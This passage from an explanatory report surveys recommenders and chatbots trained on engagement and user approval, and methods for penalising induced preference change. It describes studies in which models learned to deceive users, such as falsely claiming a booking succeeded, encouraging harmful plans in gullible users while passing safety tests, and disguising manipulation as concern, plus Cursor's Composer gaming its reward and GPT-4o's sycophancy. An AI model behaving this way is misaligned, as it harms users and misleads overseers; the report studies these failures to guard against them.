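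The studies may also have been too short and too narrow. A statement by the University of St.Gallen on the X experiment suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues. Browser extensions cannot alter feeds in mobile apps, where most people use social media. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people also does not change their friends' posts or the incentives of the people who write them. Averages can also hide large shifts in a vulnerable minority, because an average shift of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that amount or that 2 per cent of people moved by a whole standard deviation and the rest did not move.

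The evidence is fairly strong against large, rapid changes in most people's political attitudes. It bears much less on slow changes in taste, such as a growing appetite for short videos or for one kind of creator, which would be more directly useful to a system rewarded for watch time. Gun control is a poor test of such changes because many people already have firm views on it.

A platform can also detect much smaller effects than outside researchers can. With two groups of 2,500 people, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.08 standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent level. Kuaishou tested one of its RL systems on more than 20 million users, 20 per cent of the total, and compared them with the rest. An experiment of that size has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.0007 standard deviations, which is roughly a hundred times smaller. A company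 could therefore select for a shift too small for any of the academic studies to find, whether or not anyone there knew that it was a change in what people wanted.

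## Language models trained on users' approval

A bandit or recommender chooses from options that people have supplied, so it can use a pre-ticked box only if a designer has included one. A chatbot built on a language model, a neural network that generates text piece by piece, composes its own replies. Training it on users' reactions can therefore lead it to ways of winning approval that nobody supplied.

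### From a thumbs-up to a reward

Developers first train a language model to continue existing text, then tune it to give replies that people rate well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators compare two replies to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer, and its score becomes the language model's reward.

Users seldom compare two replies. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or more often nothing. Developers can use these ratings to train a reward model that predicts how likely a reply is to get a thumbs-up. They can also do without a reward model by using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which takes single replies marked good or bad and makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. KTO is named after the two psychologists because its formula borrows from their theory of gains and losses.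 In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran KTO in a loop, collecting rated conversations with the current model, training on them, and then collecting new conversations with the updated model.

Suppose several users ask a chatbot what it thinks of their plans to leave their jobs and open a café. Its replies vary a little because it picks words partly at random. If 6% of the warmer replies get a thumbs-up but only 4% of the sceptical ones do, training makes warmer replies more common. The next batch is warmer on average and probably includes some replies more flattering than any in the first. When a conversation consists of a single reply, the system is a contextual bandit whose context is the user's message.

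### Approval that a system can game

User feedback is gameable if a system can win approval by harmful or deceptive means. Williams and colleagues give several reasons why people provide gameable feedback. They like replies that agree with them. They rate advice when they read it, before they have experienced the consequences. They often can't see what the system did, such as whether an assistant that says it made a booking really made one. A few users reward harmful replies on purpose.

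The first two reasons are familiar biases. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government, connects the second with present bias, the tendency to favour one's present self over one's future self. In an example from BIT's *Align AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), someone says she wants to save money, but her assistant gradually gives looser advice because she responds better to it.

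Users who cannot see what a system did may approve of it mistakenly without any cognitive bias. Even the most careful customer would thank an assistant for a booking that it had only pretended to make. Systems can therefore game feedback without exploiting biases, and helping people reflect on their ratings would not prevent all such gaming.

Paid annotators have similar weaknesses. But, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate a reply, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. A user, by contrast, reveals a good deal about herself in the conversation she is rating.

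### Four simulated services

Williams and colleagues gave the fullest early demonstration of what training on users' approval can do to a language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training. The same Llama model also simulated the users and their ratings, except in one setting where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
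|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

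The original model did little of this, although it already tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave poor advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers because KTO has no special method for exploring. The behaviour emerged from small random differences between replies, even though safety training had discouraged it.

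The four settings reward different things. In the therapy setting, the model is rewarded for approving of an urge the user already has. The user in the advice setting is undecided, and the model gets more reward by changing what they do. The simulation assumes that anyone who follows the advice has a good experience and then rates the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues admit that this assumption is unrealistic, but the advice setting is the closest of the four to an induced preference shift, because the reward depends on the user's state afterwards.

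### Singling out gullible users

At first, every simulated user gave gameable feedback. That is reasonable for the booking setting, where nobody can see that the booking failed, but not for therapy, where many people would value hearing a hard truth. The researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Gameable users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice.

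Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving well with everybody else. It did so even when the gameable users' backgrounds did not directly describe them as gullible. The contextual bandit targeted passive visitors in the same way when it preselected the premium plan for them, but the language model picked up its cues from ordinary prose. This also satisfies the dependence condition for exploitation about as directly as an experiment can, because the same model learned opposite behaviour towards two groups that reacted differently.

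Williams and colleagues then ran their models through published tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse than the original model. When 2 per cent of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original's. These tests average over general-purpose questions, few of which sound like they come from someone who depends on a chatbot therapist, so they rarely trigger the behaviour, and a few bad replies would hardly change the average. A better test would use conversations like those in training, but usually only the developer has them.

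Neither remedy the researchers tried was reliable. One, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, reduced the harm only slightly in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. But it improved scores on the published tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed those replies and users still rated them well, so training made them more common.

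Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying to therapy users. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful reply as for the user's own good, although the training had not involved written reasoning. They caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply. Either way, someone who monitored only the reasoning could easily mistake manipulation for concern.

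The main limitation is that the users were simulated. Researchers wrote the prompts that determined what these users liked, so the study shows how gameable feedback affects training, but not how much of it real people give. The models were also small by current standards. Google's Gemma-2 models gave similar results, but the largest of them has 27 billion parameters. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to produce clearly worse behaviour. The study therefore does not show what a model might learn from months of contact with the same person.

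At about the same time, Wen and colleagues, whose study Williams and colleagues discuss, found that RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. The stakes were lower than in the therapy setting, but the evaluators were real people rather than simulated ones.

### Learning from hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can long-press a reply to give it a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it to tune a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The reward model's training data contained 100,000 messages with hearts and 900,000 without. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so at that rate the hearts came from something like 100 million messages. People who never react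 have almost no influence on how such a reward model scores replies.

The researchers gave the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then compared the three versions on live users, with a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
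| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The middle version's gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 per cent, but the largest gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. Safety scores also fell somewhat. One reason may be that users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused a request, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals.

People often send a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, so the reward model scored farewells highly. As a result, the version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, for example to a user who was typing gibberish. This behavior exploits an error in the reward model more than a bias in users. The extra farewells also explain little of the rise in hearts. If they still got hearts at twice the usual rate, they would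 account for about 2 percentage points of the 28.

Most of the gain probably came from a change of tone. Han and colleagues found that replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and companionship. The test cannot show whether the model was exploiting anyone, because some people may enjoy a warmer chatbot and nobody asked users afterwards whether the conversations had done them any good. It does show that a company can train a large model on users' reactions and get more of those reactions from real people, but the model becomes somewhat less helpful in the judgment of annotators.

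In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company behind the coding tool Cursor uses programmers' responses as a reward to train its Composer model, and can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied messages.

Composer also learned to game its reward. Its training originally discarded any example in which it issued an invalid command to another program, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it asked more and more clarifying questions before risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the training.

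Jackson and colleagues argue that this sort of cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people trying to get work done will object. The argument is persuasive for code, which a programmer can run, but less so for advice about a quarrel, because a user wrongly told that she was right may never find out.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

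The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI has not published separate tests of each change. The episode is therefore good evidence that training with user ratings can end in a sycophantic model, but weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed.

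User ratings also helped the update pass its pre-release checks. OpenAI tries out a new model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use it. A model that had learned to please people should do well on such a test, and this one did. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. As in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the testing acted as an outer loop that selected for what training had already rewarded.

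In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight. That change would help more if users tire of flattery, as readers tire of clickbait, than if flattery keeps them coming back.

### How agreement affects judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common such agreement is and how it affects people. They tested 11 widely used models on requests for personal advice and similar messages. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The models also took the writer's side in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

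Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of what they had done. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they thought its replies were better, trusted it more, and were more likely to say they would return for similar advice. A system trained to bring people back might therefore learn to flatter them too.

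The comparison model disapproved of people's behaviour, so part of the difference may come from criticism making them less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral assistant, which presents several perspectives without taking sides, and reports the effect stated in its title.

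An assistant that agrees with a user can mislead them without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) concludes that when an assistant chooses information based on a user's hypothesis, the user becomes more confident in the hypothesis but gets no closer to the truth. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary worked similarly, by arranging which rewards people would see.

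*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports less alarming results. It tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no particular instructions. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and about 200 others got feedback from one on emails they had written. Which version people used did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. With roughly 50 people per version in each study, though, the studies could have missed modest effects.

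When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the accuracy-first version was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary version and 9 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary one. These ratings suggest that training on approval would work against making the ordinary model hold to its answers when challenged, but would do little to make it more flattering.

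Records of real conversations also suggest that users can approve of conversations that are against their interests. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

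This is a correlation among people who chose to leave a rating, and Sharma and colleagues accept that it may partly reflect a real wish to hand over decisions. But some of the conversations showed signs of actual harm. In about 50 cases, users sent personal messages that the chatbot had drafted, and many soon regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, users adopted false beliefs that the chatbot had confirmed, and most of these users kept believing them. Asking users what they regret would therefore miss most of the harm from false beliefs.

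### Agents with instructions to manipulate

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a language model can manipulate people when told to, not whether training on approval produces manipulation. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations, which were about purchases for some people and emotional problems for the others. In each situation, they rated four options, one good and three harmful, then talked to an assistant and rated the options again. One assistant had instructions to help. Another had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

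People switched to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of purchase decisions with either manipulative assistant, compared with 28 or 36 per cent with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional situations, the rates were about 42 and 13 per cent respectively. The list of tactics made no significant difference to how often people switched, so the model could evidently persuade people without it.

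None of these assistants had learned to manipulate by trial and error. The ratings suggest that training on approval alone would have discouraged manipulation in the purchase decisions, where 97.5 per cent of people found the neutral assistant helpful, compared with 87 and 79 per cent for the two manipulative ones. Some participants noticed that the manipulative assistants seemed to be pushing something. A developer who rewarded the assistant for sales would create the opposite incentive, and most customers would still call it helpful. In the emotional situations, people rated the neutral assistant and the one with only a hidden aim almost equally, so training on approval would hardly have favoured one over the other.

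### Assistants and familiar biases

An assistant can also protect people from a bias. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial in which 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States answered questions designed to trigger well-known biases. One group had no help, a second could consult an assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to consult it before answering. The table compares the first and third groups.

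| Bias | What BIT varied | Effect without the assistant | Effect with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Comparing births per day in the US with 50,000 instead of 100 | Median estimate up by 24,000 | Up by 2,000 |
| Sunk cost | Having already paid $300 instead of $30 for the worse room | 29 points more kept the room | 16 points more |
| Outcome bias | One unlucky trip on the more reliable route | 32 points more chose the worse route next time | 10 points more |
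| Decoy | Adding a useless print-only subscription | 10 points fewer chose the cheapest option | 30 points fewer |

The assistant reduced the first three effects. In the anchoring case, it could supply the answer, about 9,900, so that result may not carry over to questions of taste or value. In the sunk-cost case, it explained that the free room was better no matter how much people had already spent.

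It made the decoy effect considerably larger. The question was a version of Ariely's subscription offer, and in BIT's tests the assistant identified the print-only option as a decoy. It then called the combined subscription the most logical choice in a direct comparison, which is what a decoy is meant to prompt. A user who asked for help with this bias could get a correct explanation of it, followed by advice that showed the same bias.

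Uneven drop-out makes all four results less certain. In the group without help, 94 per cent of people finished, compared with 70 per cent of those who had to use the assistant. BIT calculates that under worst-case assumptions some of the effects could shrink or reverse. An assistant given to a fourth group, which asked questions instead of giving answers, did not significantly reduce anchoring, sunk-cost or outcome bias. When BIT took the assistants away and gave everyone new sunk-cost and decoy problems, the groups no longer differed significantly, so people who had used an assistant had apparently not learned to resist either bias on their own.

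## Penalising induced preference change

A system trained on clicks or approval gets the same reward whether it satisfies a want the user already had or one it created. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that before a company deploys a recommender, it should estimate how the recommender would change users' preferences, evaluate whether the change looks unwanted, and penalise unwanted changes in the training objective. They tested all three steps on simulated users.

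### Estimating the change before deployment

The method represents a user's preferences, u, and an item, x, as lists of numbers. The item's value to the user is x · u, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. In the simulation, both are directions on a circle, so the value is the cosine of the angle between them. An item in the same direction as the user's preferences is worth 1, one at right angles is worth 0, and one in the opposite direction is worth −1.

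A company never observes a user's preferences, u. It has logs of the slates (lists of items) it showed and what each user chose from them. To infer preferences from these choices, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model in which a user with preferences u chooses item x with probability proportional to e^(β x · u). The higher β is, the more reliably the user chooses items that match her preferences. With β = 1, she is about 7 times as likely to choose a perfect match as its opposite, and with β = 4, about 3,000 times.

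They then train a neural network on the logs:

1. The network takes a user's slates and choices so far and gives a probability distribution over her preferences at the next step.
2. The choice model combines this distribution with the next slate to give a probability for each item.
3. Training adjusts the network so that the item she actually chose becomes more probable.

To predict choices well, the network has to infer how preferences change, because a user whose preferences have changed chooses differently.

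To predict the effect of a new recommender, the company lets it pick a slate, draws the user's choice at random from the predicted probabilities, adds both to the user's history and repeats. Averaging many such runs gives the user's expected preferences at each later step.

Existing users are harder to model because earlier recommenders have already influenced them. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and a third to estimate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

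### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a good change in preferences. They name a few changes that they more or less trust, called safe shifts, and treat anything far from these as suspect. They use two baselines:

- Initial preferences, meaning no change at all. They call this "very crude", since people often change their minds for reasons that have nothing to do with manipulation.
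- Natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes in a user who could take in all the available content and had full control over how her preferences developed. Nobody can collect such data, so the method substitutes the preferences she would have developed under a recommender that shows random items.

The distance between the actual preferences and a safe baseline is

D(u, u^safe) = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ^safe]

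Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t under the recommender, uₜ represents her preferences by then, and uₜ^safe represents what her preferences would have been under the safe shift. Both terms apply to the same item, so D adds up how much more she values the items she chooses than she would have under the safe shift.

Suppose a recommender moves a user from 130° on the circle to 270°, and she chooses an item there. She values it at 1. With her initial preferences, she would have valued it at the cosine of 140°, or −0.77, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance. If she had stayed at 130° and chosen an item there, the step would have added nothing.

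Only the items a user chooses contribute to D, so a listener could lose her taste for jazz without adding to it, as long as the service plays her only pop and she likes the pop as much as before. D is negative when her choices would have suited her safe self better than they suit her.

### The penalised objective

The training objective starts as engagement minus the two distances, each with a weight:

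Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ] − ν₁ D(u, u₀) − ν₂ D(u, u^rnd)

where u₀ stands for the initial preferences and u^rnd for those under a random feed. Each distance is itself a difference between two valuations of the same items, so collecting the terms and rescaling gives

Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ + ν₁′ (xₜ · u₀) + ν₂′ (xₜ · uₜ^rnd)]

- xₜ · uₜ is the value of the chosen item to the user as she is now, which is ordinary engagement.
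- xₜ · u₀ is the value the same item would have had to her at the start.
- xₜ · uₜ^rnd is the value it would have to her now if she had been using a random feed.

The new weights are ν₁′ = ν₁/(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) and ν₂′ = ν₂/(1 − ν₁ − ν₂), provided that ν₁ + ν₂ < 1. Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3. In effect, the system adds up the scores that three versions of the same person would give each item.

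In the earlier example, Bob values each exposure to conspiracy theories at 100 once he is converted, but his original self values it at −100. If we take doing nothing as the natural baseline, both of his safe selves have his original views. Each exposure after the conversion scores 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, while leaving him alone scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, so the penalised system leaves him alone at any horizon.

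This depends on the weights and on how much engagement there is to gain, because a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. Over a long horizon, the system would still convert Bob if the combined weight of the two safe terms were below about 0.82. With equal weights, it would convert him if his changed self valued each exposure at more than 230 instead of 100.

### The simulated test

Carroll and colleagues used simulated users because no one can check an estimate against real preferences. They made β depend on the user's preferences, with a peak of 1 at 80° and another of 4 at 270°. If a feed held every kind of item in equal amounts, a user at 80° would average about 0.45 per choice and a user at 270° about 0.86. A recommender therefore gains by moving people towards 270°. All users started near 130°.

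The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues in which people partly choose what to want. A simulated user tends to adopt preferences that she expects her future feed to satisfy. She expects that feed to exaggerate the current mix of items, so if two-thirds of today's items are of one kind and one-third of another, she expects eight-ninths and one-ninth from now on.

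The network was trained on 7,500 ten-step histories and predicted users' next preferences almost as well as an exact calculation using the true rules. Carroll and colleagues then trained myopic recommenders (γ = 0) and RL recommenders (γ = 0.99), with and without the penalty. The table gives the total scores for systems trained and evaluated on the true rules, so errors in the learned model do not affect the scores.

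| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, RL got the most engagement by driving users to one region of the circle, where they chose items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the distance from initial preferences, which is 7.57 for unpenalised RL and 3.72 for the unpenalised myopic system. For penalised RL it is −0.93, so users' choices suited their initial preferences slightly better than their current ones.

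A real company would have to train on the learned model of its users, because it does not know the true rules. Penalised RL trained this way still scored 15.52 when tested on the true users, while unpenalised RL scored 3.36.

The learned model was less reliable for evaluating the systems. It estimated the unpenalised system's score at 7.17 and its value by natural preferences at 1.48, when the true figures were 3.36 and −1.83. One likely reason is that the logs came from recommenders that picked slates largely at random, so the model's training data included no users whom a system was steadily pushing in one direction. The model still ranked both penalised RL systems well above the unpenalised ones. A company could use such a model to choose the safer of two recommenders, but an auditor could not rely on it to establish that either was safe.

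### The cost in engagement, and a score that is also the target

The penalty lowered RL's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. Kuaishou, for example, considered a 0.131 per cent increase in watch time worth reporting.

The 30 per cent figure compares the penalised system with one that manipulates people, in an environment that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge was designed to reward manipulation, so it is not a forecast. They say that not every real setting will reward manipulation, and where it isn't rewarded, the penalty should have less to remove. Penalised RL got 7.5 per cent less engagement than the unpenalised myopic system. The penalised myopic system got more engagement than the unpenalised one, although Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary because it pursues the penalised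 objective only one step at a time.

The summed score has a different weakness. Penalised RL was trained to maximise it, so that system's score of 16.05 shows that the training worked, not that users were better off. Carroll and colleagues defend the sum as a hedge, arguing that it approximates true value better than any one of its parts. The comparison between the two unpenalised systems is more informative, since neither was trained on the sum. RL scored 35 per cent lower than the myopic system, and plots show that it also shifted users' preferences much further. Whether that shift was bad is still a judgement, and Carroll and colleagues appeal to the reader's intuition by asking what we would think if the circle were a political spectrum.

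### A random feed as the natural baseline

A random feed also changes people. In the simulation, it moved users away from where they had started and towards the peak at 80°. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, interests eventually drifted under random recommendations too.

The effect of a random feed depends on the catalogue. If a tenth of the videos on a service promote gambling, so does a tenth of its random feed, and the "natural" shift includes the effect of these videos on people who would never have looked for them. The company influences this baseline whenever it pays creators to make more of something. People without a recommender would also behave differently from people with a random one, since they could search, ask friends or do something else with their evening.

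Carroll and colleagues call the random feed an approximation and argue that it at least removes the recommender's agency. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) find the reasoning behind the penalty promising but this execution "lacking". *Constructive Alignment* leaves the baseline open, suggesting that minimal intervention may suit some services while a human tutor may be the right comparison for educational software. It adds that no intervention is an inadequate baseline for someone already on a harmful path, such as an addiction.

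The method also has a practical problem. Half of the simulated logs came from a recommender that showed a fully mixed feed 80 per cent of the time, so the network had plenty of examples close to the baseline it had to predict. Real services rarely show anyone a random feed for long, and many people would leave if they did.

### Assuming how preferences produce choices

If the choice model is wrong, the estimated preferences will be wrong too. Suppose a reader likes two articles equally but, 70 per cent of the time, clicks on whichever is at the top. If the choice model ignores position, she will appear to prefer the top article. If the site has always put article A there, the estimates will show a preference for A from the start and no change. If the site started doing so last month, they will show a preference shift that never happened.

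Carroll and colleagues reply that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable. Without one, researchers would have to infer from choices alone both how hidden preferences develop and how they produce choices. Existing algorithms for that task assume linear dynamics and a known number of hidden variables, neither of which is realistic for people. They add that earlier simulations, including those by Krueger and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans, made a much stronger assumption by specifying the entire rule by which preferences change.

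They tested the method with the wrong values of β. Estimates stayed close to the exact calculation when the error in β was moderate and got worse when it was larger. Predictions of choices also got worse. Since a company can observe choices, it could compare several choice models and keep the one that predicts best. This would help with the two articles if the site sometimes swapped their positions. If it never did, a model with a position effect and one without could predict her clicks equally well.

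Few other researchers have tried to learn preference change from data. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes one other such model, but it mainly covers preference shifts caused by factors outside the recommender.

### Changes that people want

Diana, the tired woman with an AI personal trainer, has the same numbers as Bob. Under the penalised objective, the trainer would therefore leave her on the couch, even though her energised self would be glad of the exercise. Ashton and Franklin give a milder example. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he misses out on so many dishes. A recipe service that gradually gave him the taste would be penalised under both baselines, because his initial self doesn't enjoy mushrooms and his random-feed self probably doesn't either.

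They conclude that a system needs to know people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. They suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change someone and ask permission first, somewhat as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. They concede that a recommender might then learn to change the meta-preferences.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the penalty will apply to some harmless or welcome changes. They say the list of safe shifts is deliberately incomplete, and that a large distance is a reason to investigate a recommender rather than proof that it manipulates. That is a good answer when people use D to evaluate a system, but a weaker one when D is part of the training objective, because the system then avoids the change before anyone can investigate.

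### Whether the penalty catches a standing bias

A pre-ticked box for priority boarding does not change how much a traveller wants it. Her actual, initial and natural selves therefore value the purchase equally, so D is zero and the penalty has no effect.

The engagement term might help, because in this method it is the value of the chosen item to the user, not the sale. A traveller with no use for priority boarding gets little value from buying it. But the company has to infer her preferences from what she buys. Unless its choice model includes the default effect, the company will take the purchase as a sign that she wanted to board early.

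Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, avoid this problem by measuring the two kinds of influence separately. They first show a simulated user every item on its own, record how likely she is to click on it, and count the items with the highest scores as her favourites. They then let a recommender put together lists, and record the click rate and the share of clicks that go to favourites. They also compare her ranking of favourites before and after many rounds.

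In one test, the user chooses between a fast, expensive way to travel, which is her favourite, and a slow, cheap one. A third option is a decoy, slightly slower and more expensive than the slow one. Moving the slow option and its decoy to the top of the list raised the click rate from 25.6 to 26.4 per cent and cut the favourite's share of clicks from 50 to 24 per cent. When a middling option replaced the decoy, putting the slow option first did not raise the click rate. A system that maximises clicks therefore has an incentive to demote the favourite only when the decoy is present. The user's preferences do not change, so a penalty on preference change would not apply.

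Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated user fitted to logs of 35,000 real queries. Ordering each list to maximise clicks produced 18 per cent more clicks than ordering it by the user's own preferences, but the share of clicks going to the user's favourites fell from 84 to 55 per cent. Recommenders trained on a mixture of both kinds of list produced results much closer to those of the preference-ordered lists, with favourites getting 72 to 75 per cent of clicks.

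Their last simulator, fitted to logs from an online game company, covers many rounds and lets preferences change. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1, an RL system that maximised clicks shifted preferences by 0.77. A system that always ranked items by the user's initial preferences shifted them by 0.65. Most of the measured change therefore happened even when the ranking followed the user's initial preferences, and a penalty based on those preferences alone would count that change against both systems.

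Sometimes a recommender changes users' preferences by exploiting a bias they already have, and the penalty can then apply to that change. In Carroll and colleagues' own simulation, users expect future feeds to exaggerate the current one, and the recommender exploits those expectations to shift their preferences. The paper attributes the expectations to availability bias, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind.

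To catch the other cases, a penalty would have to compare what people choose from a list with what they think of each item separately. Zhu and colleagues recommend that future systems maximise engagement subject to a limit on manipulation. Their measure of favourites could provide this limit in a simulation, where asking a user about every item takes no effort. With real people, a company would have to show items alone or ask for ratings, and could do so only for a sample.

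### Later penalties and constraints

Nobody appears to have published a test of a penalty on preference change with real users. Later work has varied what to penalise and how.

*Constructive Alignment* replaces the penalty with a constraint, called bounded influence. At each step, it takes the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under the system], E[θₜ under the baseline])

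The sum of these distances must stay within a budget B, and no single distance may exceed a cap δ_max. The budget limits the total change and the cap keeps it gradual. Unlike the penalty on converting Bob, neither limit can be outweighed by extra engagement. But the formula compares averages. If a system were equally likely to push someone to the far left or the far right, her expected position could stay the same, and Δ would be zero even though she was certain to end up at one extreme. Comparing the whole distributions would fix this. The paper includes no experiment.

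Designers can also penalise harm instead of preference change. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024, some of whom work at Meta) considers a service that never recommends harmful content, although users may find it elsewhere when they ignore the recommendations. Suppose a user accepts a recommendation 80 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent of what she picks for herself is harmful. Then 6 per cent of her choices are harmful. If her tastes never change, the service can reduce this share only by getting more clicks. Chee and colleagues prove that, in this case, a harm penalty of any size leaves the best policy unchanged.

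The penalty starts to matter once the system takes changes in taste into account. A recommendation might raise the click rate to 90 per cent but also give the user a taste for similar, harmful material, so that 60 per cent of what she finds herself is harmful. Since she finds something herself only in the 10 per cent of cases when she doesn't click, the overall rate of harmful choices is again 6 per cent. Chee and colleagues compared a policy that allowed for such changes with one that assumed fixed tastes, using a simulation based on film ratings. They counted a film as harmful if parents' guides rated some aspect of it "severe". For science fiction, the policy that allowed for changes led to fewer harmful choices (3.7 per cent, against 5.4) and more clicks (81 per cent, against 75).

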